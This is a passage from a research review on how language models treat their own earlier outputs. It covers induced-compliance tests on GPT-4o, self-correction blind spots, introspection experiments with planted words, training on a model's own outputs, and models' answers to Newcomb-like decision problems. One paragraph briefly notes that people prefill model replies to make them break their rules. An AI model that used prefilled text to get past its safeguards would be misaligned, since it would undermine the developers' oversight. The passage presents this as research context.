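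The meanings of "sport" and "dangerous" did not change with the prompt, so a reversal this large can't come from reasoning about chess alone. The model might be inferring something about the speaker, since an assistant and a random adult could differ in how consistent they are. It might also have learned a habit about sequences of yeses and noes that depends on the role. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

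Armstrong did not test whether it matters who gave the first answer. He always put that answer in the model's own turn, so he could not compare its effect with that of the same "Yes" from a user. The models had not generated the answers themselves, and all the answers were single words. He switched off the explicit reasoning that Qwen3 models can do before answering, and he tested no model above 73 billion parameters. A larger model that reasons first might identify its first answer as odd and disregard it.

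### What people learn from their own behaviour

Psychologists have studied a similar effect in people since the 1950s. In an induced-compliance experiment, a researcher gets participants to argue for a position they reject, for example by asking them to help out by writing an essay. Afterwards, the participants often like the position better. The change is larger if they believe they chose to write the essay, and some studies find a change only in that case.

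Leon Festinger attributed such results to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's behaviour. The essay is already written, so changing the belief is the easiest way to relieve the discomfort. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) gives the example of a smoker who learns about the risks and reminds himself of a grandmother who chain-smoked to 90.

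Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. He argued that people partly infer their attitudes as an outside observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. They rely on this most when their inner sense of what they think is weak.

On this theory, it is easy to see why choice matters. Suppose half of a group like a certain politician. When free to choose, 60% of those who like him and 20% of those who don't will write an essay in his favour. An observer who sees such an essay should put the probability that its author likes him at

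(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If an employer orders everybody to write the essay and they all comply, the probability stays at 0.5. The order makes the action independent of the author's attitude, so the essay is no longer evidence of that attitude. The calculation depends on P(a | θ), the probability of the action given the attitude, which is the same factor that separates conditioning from intervening.

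Bem's theory is therefore about evidential updating, or how people revise their beliefs after acting. People who have written an essay may infer from it that they like the politician, but the theory doesn't require that they wrote it in order to find out.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o. They had it write a positive essay about Vladimir Putin, a negative one, or one on an unrelated topic. They told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should ignore the essay and give its true views. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including his overall leadership and his impact on Russia.

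In a first study with 150 runs, GPT-4o's average rating of Putin was about one standard deviation higher after it wrote a positive essay about him than after it wrote an unrelated one, and about one standard deviation lower after it wrote a negative essay. According to the Harvard Gazette, it rated his overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one.

The second study, with 900 runs, varied the wording of the request. Half of the runs ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The other half told it that it could freely choose, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. These are the average ratings in the preprint, in standard deviations:

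| Essay | Ordered | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o wrote under orders and 2.32 when it had a choice, so about three-quarters of the gap appeared even without a choice. By contrast, people in most studies change their attitudes little after acting under orders.

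Lehr and colleagues accept that much of the shift may be what they call a context window effect. A model that has just produced several hundred words of praise is likely to continue in the same tone. They argue that this can't explain why the shift is larger when the model has a choice, because the tone is the same either way. To check whether GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate 600 of the essays. Controlling for the ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but say it is unclear how closely its behaviour matches the mechanism in people.

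But the context contains the offer of a choice as well as the essay. A person who volunteers to praise a politician is more likely to admire him than one who is told to, and a model that predicts human text well should have learned this. It would then predict a higher rating after a voluntary essay even if the rating were somebody else's. The effect of choice is good evidence that GPT-4o takes account of the circumstances in which text was written, but a model could show this effect without having a self.

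The inference was also a poor one in GPT-4o's case, because the model wrote praise or criticism depending on which the researchers said they needed. An observer who knew this would learn almost nothing about its prior opinion from either essay. GPT-4o's inference therefore seems to have depended partly on whether it had a choice, as Bem's theory predicts, but it didn't account for how completely the request had determined that choice, a mistake people often make too.

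GPT-4o wrote all of the essays, so this test, unlike Armstrong's, shows how a model responds to its actual output. However, no condition gave it an essay by another author. If it had rated Putin just as highly after reading a stranger's voluntary praise, the results would reflect persuasion or tone more than self-perception. Both studies also used only one model and one politician.

### Does it matter whose turn the text is in?

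*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tests whether a language model "believes its own responses", meaning whether its confidence in an answer follows the evidence for it. The experiments varied passages in the prompt rather than the model's earlier output, so the results bear only indirectly on authorship, but one of them is relevant to guesses.

In some of the passages, the writer reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. Without any passage, GPT-3.5 answered 67% of a set of science questions correctly. Given one of these passages, it answered 85% correctly, about as many as with proper evidence. Its stated confidence barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84, whereas proper evidence raised it to 0.94. So it adopted the answer even though the passage gave little reason to trust it. A model that has guessed faces the same problem with its own text, which usually isn't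 labelled as a guess. However, the guesses in this experiment were always right, and GPT-3.5 may have recognised some of the answers.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the mistake is "The answer is 3". The model objected and gave the right answer when the mistake was in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when the mistake was in its own reply.

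He used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted mistakes, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. He defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's turn).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, and was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could correct the same mistakes in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. This agrees with the snowballing experiments, in which models rejected most of their own false claims in a new session.

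A model that treated its own output as an intervention would give it less weight than a user's words. The models in Tsui's experiment did the opposite, and often left mistakes in their own turn uncorrected while correcting the user's. But the pigeonholing study found that wrong answers from the assistant and from the user did similar damage. One difference is that the pigeonholing study put the wrong answers in earlier turns, so the model always began a fresh reply, while in Tsui's experiment it had to interrupt a reply already under way.

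The blind spot may exist because writers usually delete the mistakes they notice rather than publish a correction. A reader who notices a mistake may well reply to point it out, so a model trained on the resulting text would learn to expect corrections from a second speaker but not from the first. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in the example answers that developers use to train models. The typical answer had none in five ordinary collections. In two large collections of reasoning examples, it had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

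Two of his experiments support this explanation. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though few of the examples were about mathematics. Appending "Wait" to the mistake, with no training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%. After such a mistake, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with its reasoning switched off, 79% with "Wait" added, and 89% with its reasoning switched on. Other reasoning models also had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the mistake was in their own turn.

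Tsui also found a signal inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, that reflects whose turn a mistake is in. He averaged the difference in activations between mistakes in the model's own turn and mistakes in the user's, then subtracted it while the model processed a mistake in its own turn. In most tests, the models then corrected more mistakes, whereas changing the activations in a random direction generally made little difference. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes produced the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it corrected the mistake, as if it were replying to someone else's message.

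So these models do distinguish their own turn from the user's, and the distinction affects what they do. Tsui limits his claims to roles in a conversation, not authorship, because moving a mistake from one speaker to the other in his design also moves it to a different turn, so he could not vary the two separately. The models also had not written the mistakes in the main experiment. When he took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how often they missed a mistake they could have caught, and it is far lower than readers might expect for ordinary use from the figure of 64.5%.

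### Words that the model did not choose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could recognise words planted in their answers. He showed the model a sentence, such as one about a painting on a wall, and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

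A model could get this right in two ways. It could reread the sentence and detect that "bread" is an unlikely response, or it could compare "bread" with what it had been about to produce. The second is possible because the model can still use its activations from earlier tokens, and those just before the reply include a prediction of the next token. The sampler has not drawn anything at that point, so this prediction is the closest thing the model has to an intention.

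To find out which it was, Lindsey altered the earlier activations. He worked out the pattern that represents "bread" and added it while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted word, without changing the text. Lindsey reports that the model now accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the word had occurred to it. Adding the pattern after the planted word did not have a similar effect. The model must therefore have relied at least partly on its earlier activations, because rereading the unchanged text would have given the same verdict as before.

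Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and some other models showed it more weakly. Lindsey suggests the effect may be useful because people prefill replies to get models to break their rules, and developers train models to resist this. He used only a few wordings of the prompt, and models never encounter altered activations in normal use. He regards models' introspective abilities as unreliable and dependent on context.

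In a related experiment, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best setting. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test extensively with large open models and found that they could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it. They tended to name common, concrete things instead. If the same is true of planted words, a model might detect that "bread" was wrong without being able to identify the word it would otherwise have written.

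### Do models mark any output as their own act?

None of these experiments shows a language model treating its own output as an intervention. That would require a model to recognize text as its own and then disregard what the text would normally indicate about its author's knowledge. Models have some ability to recognize their own text, but there is little evidence that they then disregard what it would normally indicate.

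Models can use turn markers to identify their own output, but anyone can write in the assistant's turn. The check that Lindsey found is better because it can detect a planted word within that turn. But it measures how well a word fits the model's prediction, not who produced it. A planted word will pass if it fits, as "bread" did once Lindsey had altered the prediction, and an unlikely word that the model did sample may fail.

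Whether an output fits the model's prediction is also the wrong test for auto-suggestive delusion. In the two-box game, whichever box the sampler draws will fit the prediction, so the model could correctly say that it meant to open that box. It would still be wrong to conclude that the prize is inside. To avoid this mistake, the model needs to take into account that it chose without information about where the prize was.

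The reasoning models in Tsui's study overcame most of the blind spot, but they may have done so by working out the answer again. This works well for arithmetic, and it doesn't require a model to know who made the mistake. It doesn't help when the context doesn't contain the answer and the model can't work it out. For example, suppose a model has guessed "Maxwell" as the author of a paper. Unless it keeps track of the fact that this was a guess, rereading the context will give it only the original question and the name.

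## Does training a model on its own outputs remove the effect?

A model that guesses "Maxwell" can't tell from its context how good the guess was, but it could learn from experience how often such guesses are right. Developers can give it that experience through on-policy training, which means training it on its own output, as in reinforcement learning. In small games this removes most of the delusion. The evidence on large language models is mixed, and much of it concerns arithmetic errors, where no information is hidden.

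### What changes when the data are the model's own

In the expert's record of the two-box game, an opened box always contains the prize. Suppose the model now plays 1,000 games, choosing boxes at random, and a trainer records the results. The model finds the prize about 500 times. Its choices don't depend on where the prize is, so in this record P(θ | a) equals P(θ), and conditioning on the choice gives the same probability of finding the prize as intervening, 1/2. Douglas and colleagues prove that a model retrained on such games learns the correct probability by ordinary prediction. The model doesn't need to see θ or represent an intervention. The new record also includes games in which the player opens the wrong box and finds a frog, which the expert's record lacked.

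The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose a model gives "Maxwell" a probability of 0.20, and a checker replies "right" or "wrong" each time the model guesses him. If the model is well calibrated, the checker replies "right" 20% of the time. A model trained on these conversations should then give Maxwell a probability of 0.20 after naming him, down from 0.95.

The proof requires that each game use a new random value of the hidden variable and that the result come from the real game. If the model writes the result as well as the choice, it will write "prize" every time, and retraining will teach it the same mistake again. Ortega and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which developers add a lot of model-generated text to the training corpus, and learning from it only confirms the model's delusions.

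The model also needs some sign of who is playing. If a trainer mixes 1,000 of the model's games with 1,000 of the expert's and leaves them unlabelled, an opened box contains the prize in 1,500 of 2,000 games. The model learns a probability of 3/4, which is wrong for both players.

On-policy training does not remove a connection that holds for the model's own choices. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a good predictor's forecast is connected to what the model itself chooses, so the model should keep treating its choice as evidence about the forecast.

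### Letting an expert correct the model as it plays

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual teaching, uses an expert who is present during training. Each move goes as follows:

1. At the start of a game, the trainer draws θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take.
3. The program draws an action from these probabilities and carries it out. This action becomes part of the model's context.
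4. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The program then discards the expert's action, which affects neither the game nor the context.
5. The game responds, and the model incurs a second loss if it predicted the response badly.

Suppose the prize is in box 2, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2, and the program draws box 1. The expert would have opened box 2, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss would have been the same if the program had drawn box 2, because it depends on the prediction and not on the action. Box 1 contains a frog. If the model gets another try, the expert again chooses box 2, and over many games the model learns to switch boxes after finding a frog. It also learns to expect a frog half the time when it opens a box.

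Ortega and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any history of actions and observations, training moves the model's prediction towards the expert's average action over the possible values of θ, with each value weighted by P(θ) times the probability of the observations. The weights don't include P(a | θ), the factor that causes the delusion, because the model chose its own actions without seeing θ.

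If the model were trained to predict the action it took, the adjustments would cancel out on average. The program drew that action from the model's own probabilities, so those probabilities already predict it as well as possible.

The main drawback is the need for an expert who knows θ and can respond to any situation the model gets into. Recordings can't replace the expert because they don't include what the same expert would have done after the model's mistake. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem and expect any solution to need assumptions about the hidden variable.

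Language adds a further difficulty, because either the user or the model may write any word. With two possible words in each of three positions, there are 8 texts. If each word can also be either an action or an observation, there are 4³ = 64 histories, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each.

DAgger follows a similar procedure, but its purpose is to train the learner for situations missing from the expert's recordings. For example, a car may drift towards the edge of its lane when all the recordings show good drivers in the middle. DAgger wasn't meant to address cases where the expert knows something the learner doesn't.

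### A padlock and a game of tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues corrected their network without using an expert. The network had first learned from experts who knew the padlock's code. They then had it play games itself, with five of the 15 switches unknown to it, labelled each game as a success or a failure, and trained it for another 2,000 steps on the results.

The delusion measure fell from 1.386 to 0.177. A simpler version with three unknown switches shows what the network had to learn. Flipping them one after another tries 4 of the 8 possible settings, so the padlock should open about half the time. According to Douglas and colleagues, a network trained only on experts predicts with near certainty that it will open.

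Retraining raised the network's success rate at finding the code only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once passes through 6 of their 32 settings, which gives a success rate of 18.75%, so both figures are close to what a single pass allows. To do much better, the network would have had to keep trying after a failure. The researchers expected retraining to encourage this, but the small gain is little evidence that it did, even if the network learned that its guesses may be wrong.

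The experts' recordings were still valuable. A network that learned from random play alone opened the padlock in only 0.05% of games. Douglas and colleagues therefore suggest first learning a task's structure from experts, which takes a lot of data, and then removing the delusion, which takes less.

They also prove a theorem about predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model judges a first move by how other players would have followed it up. Let π₀ be the policy of the recorded players. Condition it on success to get a new policy, let that policy play, keep its successful games, retrain on them, and repeat:

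π_{k+1}(a | s) = π_k(a | s, success).

The theorem states that these policies converge to an optimal one. It assumes a finite game in which the player sees the full state s, the final state and action determine the probability of success, and π₀ gives every action some probability in every state. It also treats the model as a perfect predictor at each round. For a game with a single move, the proof is short, because Bayes' rule gives

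π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(success | a)^k,

and as k grows, the actions with the highest chance of success crowd out the rest.

The three-round card game is an example of this with several moves. Playing three diamonds always wins, opening with a heart wins half the time, and the players in the recorded games choose at random.

| Times conditioned on winning | Probability of opening with a diamond | Win rate |
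|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The best opening becomes less common at first, because random players rarely follow it up well. After one round, an opening diamond always wins in the model's own games, and the odds of choosing it double with each further round. No hidden variable affects the choices in such a game, so the final policy is best under both EDT and CDT.

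To test this, Douglas and colleagues trained a network of 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They then conditioned it on winning, had it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it on those games. They did this twice. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. They measured incoherence as the difference between the network's predictions with and without conditioning on a win.

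| | Score when moving first | Score when moving second | Incoherence when moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 |

After retraining, the network played better, even when moving second, although it had always moved first in the retraining games. But its incoherence was slightly higher than before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. The reason for the better scores is uncertain, because practice against a weak opponent could raise them without making the network more coherent.

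### Does it matter whose mistakes the model practises on?

Language models give long answers with most steps visible, so researchers have mainly studied whether a model can recover from a wrong step. Supervised training on examples of recovery is cheaper than reinforcement learning, and a programmer can make these examples by inserting errors into correct solutions.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four wrong steps into 20% of the training solutions, and followed each with a statement that the model had made a mistake and then the correct step. They computed the training loss on the statement and the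 correction but not on the wrong step, so the models did not learn to make the error.

Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about 10 points and Gemma did not improve. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and let the models continue. Some of these errors were artificial, and others came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions, so the second kind were errors the models tended to make on their own.

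The models recognised most of the artificial errors but far fewer of the natural ones. Recognition fell from 94% to 8% for Qwen on Sudoku and from 83% to 20% for Gemma on multiplication. Qwen still recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of artificial ones. After announcing a mistake, the models often wrote the same wrong step again.

The artificial errors were realistic. For at least 95% of the natural errors in multiplication, the program that inserted errors produced the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries. The difference between the two kinds must therefore lie in when they occur. A wrong digit in a random place usually conflicts with what the model would have written there, which may be enough for the model to detect it. A natural error causes no such conflict, because the model was inclined to write it. Lindsey found a similar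 limit with planted words, which Claude models accepted as their own once he had made the words fit the models' predictions.

This qualifies Tsui's finding that 5,306 examples of reasoning greatly reduced the self-correction blind spot, because he measured the blind spot with planted mistakes. Training on corrections can teach a model to catch planted mistakes but leave it unable to catch its own.

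Wu and colleagues think their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own mistakes. They did not train any model that way, so they infer this advantage rather than measure it. Reinforcement learning differs from their method in other ways, such as rewarding whole answers.

*Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a compromise in which training is still supervised but uses mistakes the model made itself. The method starts from wrong partial solutions that the model wrote, samples new continuations, and trains the model on those that recover. As in counterfactual teaching, the mistake stays in the context, but the loss is computed only on the continuation.

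### How far reinforcement learning helps

Some results suggest that reinforcement learning reduces the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply showed no self-conditioning in the adding task, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning, and every model except DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

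But in the same study, two large models without special training in reasoning, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, recovered about as well on competition mathematics as QwQ, a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning. The study suggests that QwQ's training may have tied its abilities to its own writing style, so that it did worse when continuing text in another format. If so, on-policy training could make a model better at handling its own errors but worse at handling planted ones, which most experiments use.

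Reinforcement learning may not change how a model reads its own text in general. Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning, and its developers used reinforcement learning before they combined the two modes. Yet Tsui found a large blind spot whenever reasoning was off. He suggests that the conversation's format selects between two patterns of behaviour. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to check its work when it reasons, without removing the underlying tendency.

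Reinforcement learning is not always necessary either. Tsui tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained with supervised learning alone, on about 600,000 examples of reasoning containing corrections. Their blind spots were 84% smaller on average than those of the models they came from. The smaller of the two still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

The most direct comparison comes from Nam and colleagues, whose small models resisted planted wrong answers much better if their training had included some. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes lowered accuracy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a basic science question, Qwen2.5 3B was right 72% of the time before training, 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 92% after training with planted mistakes. Averaged over models and tasks, training with planted mistakes led to higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement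 learning, by 43% when the mistake was attributed to the assistant and by 60% when it was attributed to the user. The gains were uneven, and Qwen3 4B stayed at 58% to 59% on reasoning questions with either kind of training.

One explanation is that a model learns to handle its own output only where that output appears in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single questions exposes a model to mistakes in its own reasoning, but never to its finished wrong answers in earlier turns. The model could then learn to correct itself mid-answer but still be misled by its earlier answers in a long conversation. In the pigeonholing experiments, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason before answering, was much less accurate when earlier turns contained wrong answers.

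Nam and colleagues found that models trained on planted mistakes did not reliably do better when they had to revise their own wrong answers over several turns. The training helps a model solve a problem as well as it would have without the misleading context, but a model that has just failed may not be able to solve the problem even without that context.

### Learning from unchecked answers

A simpler way to train a model on its own output is to treat its answers as correct. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) did this with small networks, most of which had 14 million parameters. They first trained each network on easy problems with correct answers. In every later round, the network answered slightly harder problems, and the researchers added its answers to the training data.

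On some tasks this worked well without any checking of the answers. A network that had learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards, eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Another that had learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits eventually copied strings of more than 120. The networks' answers made good training data because they were nearly always correct on problems one step harder than those the networks had already learned.

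On harder tasks, errors built up because the wrong answers from each round became training examples for the next. Accuracy fell after a few rounds on addition with numbers written the usual way and on finding paths through mazes. In multiplication, accuracy on pairs of six-digit numbers had reached only 13.7% after seven rounds.

Lee and colleagues prevented this without using any correct answers. They discarded suspiciously short answers, since the networks often left out steps. They also trained five networks separately and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. For products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, single networks were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers on which at least four agreed were right 93% of the time. With both filters, the networks learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

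Voting works here because separately trained networks make different mistakes. Voting would not remove an auto-suggestive delusion, because networks that learn from the same experts learn the same delusion. Five networks trained on the expert's record of the two-box game would all predict that an opened box contains the prize.

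## How do language models choose when their choice is evidence but not a cause?

Training can correct what a model predicts after it acts without determining how it will choose. In a Newcomb-like problem, a model could know exactly what its choice is evidence of and still follow either EDT or CDT. Researchers have studied such choices mainly by giving models written scenarios, with no real money involved, and recording their answers.

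### A benchmark of Newcomb-like problems

Oesterheld and colleagues published a collection of these scenarios in December 2024, now called DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions, which have right answers. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. These have no agreed answer, so researchers record whether the model's choice matches EDT, CDT, both or neither.

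*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the benchmark to measure how similarly two models answer, gives some examples. In one attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma. One copy chooses first, but the other doesn't see its choice, and the model must say whether to cooperate or defect. In one capability question, a predictor is about to offer Alice a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask.

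The mask helps Alice if she follows EDT. Without it, she will see inside the boxes and take both, and a predictor that foresees this will leave out the million. With the mask on, she will take one box and get the million. An agent following CDT would gain nothing from the mask, because it takes both boxes either way.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. The model can therefore work out what each theory recommends, so confusion about the scenarios is unlikely to explain much of its answers to the attitude questions.

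Models with higher capability scores also tend to give more answers that agree with EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues reported this in 2024 and also found that models with better results on general tests such as MMLU were more likely to take one box. In more recent results, the correlation between capability on DTBench and rejection of CDT was about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 for Anthropic's models alone and 0.55 for OpenAI's.

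The attitude score is a rough measure, because a model can give the "CDT" answer to some questions without accepting CDT. In a comment on the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, identified sixteen such confounded questions among those on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could also think that no warning is necessary.

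Cooper sorted the remaining 17 questions by whether EDT agrees with functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. The two theories agree on 13 of the 17, so a high EDT score could equally well be a high FDT score.

### Why would more capable models reject CDT?

Nobody has established why more capable models tend to reject CDT. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two, so we can't assume that the models agree because better reasoners recognise the right answer, though people who favour one box may think so.

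Another possibility is that all models lean towards EDT to the same degree, and more capable ones are better at working out which answer it recommends. To test this, the researchers asked models several questions about each scenario, some about what EDT or CDT would recommend and others about what the model would do. If this explanation were right, a model's overall capability would not help predict its choice once we knew how well it understood that scenario. But overall capability still helped predict the choice.

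The cause might also be the training text. Users of the internet forum LessWrong have discussed decision theory for many years and mostly favour taking one box. If Anthropic's models learned from more of these discussions, or from other text influenced by them, that could explain why the pattern is so strong in those models. Other developers may have trained their models on Claude's answers, which would spread the opinion. These are guesses, since the developers have not published the information needed to check them. Among Anthropic's leading models, rejection of CDT also correlates with release date at 0.97, so almost anything that Anthropic changed steadily over time could be responsible.

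In some of their answers, models may also be deferring to others. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but one box when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers generally think. If it was deferring, the wording of a question affects which group's opinion the model repeats.

### Asking models what they would do

In an informal test in June 2025, every current model tested on Newcomb's problem took one box. In a similar test in early 2026, three models from Chinese developers (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) and four from American ones (Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5.2) all took one box. The prompt in the second test asked for each model's "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and a probability puzzle, along with its confidence in each.

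These tests are very small. The 2026 results come from about one conversation per model, with a few repeats, and the tester warned that the word "personal" might have influenced the answers. Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer when the tester repeated the question.

The tester then asked whether the models would change their minds if the opaque box could contain $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both, though Gemini became much less confident. This version is more informative than the original because EDT itself recommends both boxes unless the predictor is almost perfect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is worth

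0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991,

while taking both is worth

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 ≈ $1,010.

Taking one box has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek assumed 99% accuracy, calculated the expected values and switched to both boxes. Grok calculated about the same expected values but still took one box. CDT recommends both boxes here, and with these numbers EDT and FDT do too, so Grok's choice fits none of the three theories. Claude also kept to one box, but it assumed the predictor was reliable enough that one box would bring $1,001 and both would bring $1,000. On that assumption, its answer agrees with EDT.

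Claude added that one box had appealed to it partly because the prize was large, and that switching at lower stakes would show it had not been acting on principle. The second claim is wrong if the principle is EDT, because an agent that maximises E[U | a] should pay attention to the stakes and switch when they are low enough.

The smoking lesion separates the theories in another way. CDT recommends smoking and taking both boxes, while a simple version of EDT recommends not smoking and taking one box. FDT recommends smoking and taking one box, because an accurate predictor may run the agent's decision procedure but the lesion does not. EDT also allows smoking if the tickle defence works in this case. Six of the seven models chose to smoke, all but Kimi with high confidence, and Qwen3-Max again declined to answer. Some of the models mentioned FDT, and others reached the same choice without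 naming it.

These two answers don't show that the models follow FDT, because a model that had learned the popular answer to each problem separately would give the same pair. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are the two most famous examples in decision theory, and most writers who discuss the lesion think that abstaining is absurd. Claude Opus 4.7's results on DTBench give some support to this suspicion. One of the 13 questions mentioned above is a version of the smoking lesion in which, according to Cooper, both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend the equivalent of smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. This is only one question, but a model applying a theory should have recognised the structure.

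The choice the models agree on is also more popular on LessWrong than among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, the most common answer was to take both boxes, at about 39%. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 LessWrong users, about nine times as many chose one box as chose both. Some models in the 2025 test called the predictor "Omega", as LessWrong users do. A better test would put new problems in unfamiliar language. DTBench partly does this, because most of its questions are original, but a model could still apply an opinion it learned from discussions of the famous cases.

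### Training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself

If models have learned their opinions on decision theory, further training should be able to change them. In August 2026, researchers tested this with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another instance with the same weights and prompt. In one, two traders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. Kimi's points depend on both choices.

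| | Copy holds | Copy slashes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi holds | 1 | −1 |
| Kimi slashes | 2 | 0 |

Some prompts offered 10 points instead of 2 for slashing against a copy that held. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

For each prompt, the program sampled 16 answers from Kimi. It scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then made answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose that 12 of the answers hold and 4 slash. An answer that holds faces 11 others that hold and 4 that slash, so its score is

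(11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.47.

An answer that slashes faces 12 that hold and 3 that slash, and its score is

(12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60.

The group's average is 0.75. Training therefore makes holding less probable and slashing more probable. With these payoffs, an answer that slashes scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than one that holds, however many of the 16 hold. If all 16 make the same choice, they all get the same score and training changes nothing.

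Meanwhile, the group's average score falls from 0.75 to 0 as the last cooperators disappear, because the average equals the share of answers that hold. If all sixteen answers had held, each would have scored 1. The scoring method can't reward a group for all holding, because it compares answers within the group, where each faces nearly the same opponents. It measures what an answer gains by slashing while the other choices stay the same, which is the comparison used in CDT. An agent following EDT would instead ask how many copies are likely to hold if it holds.

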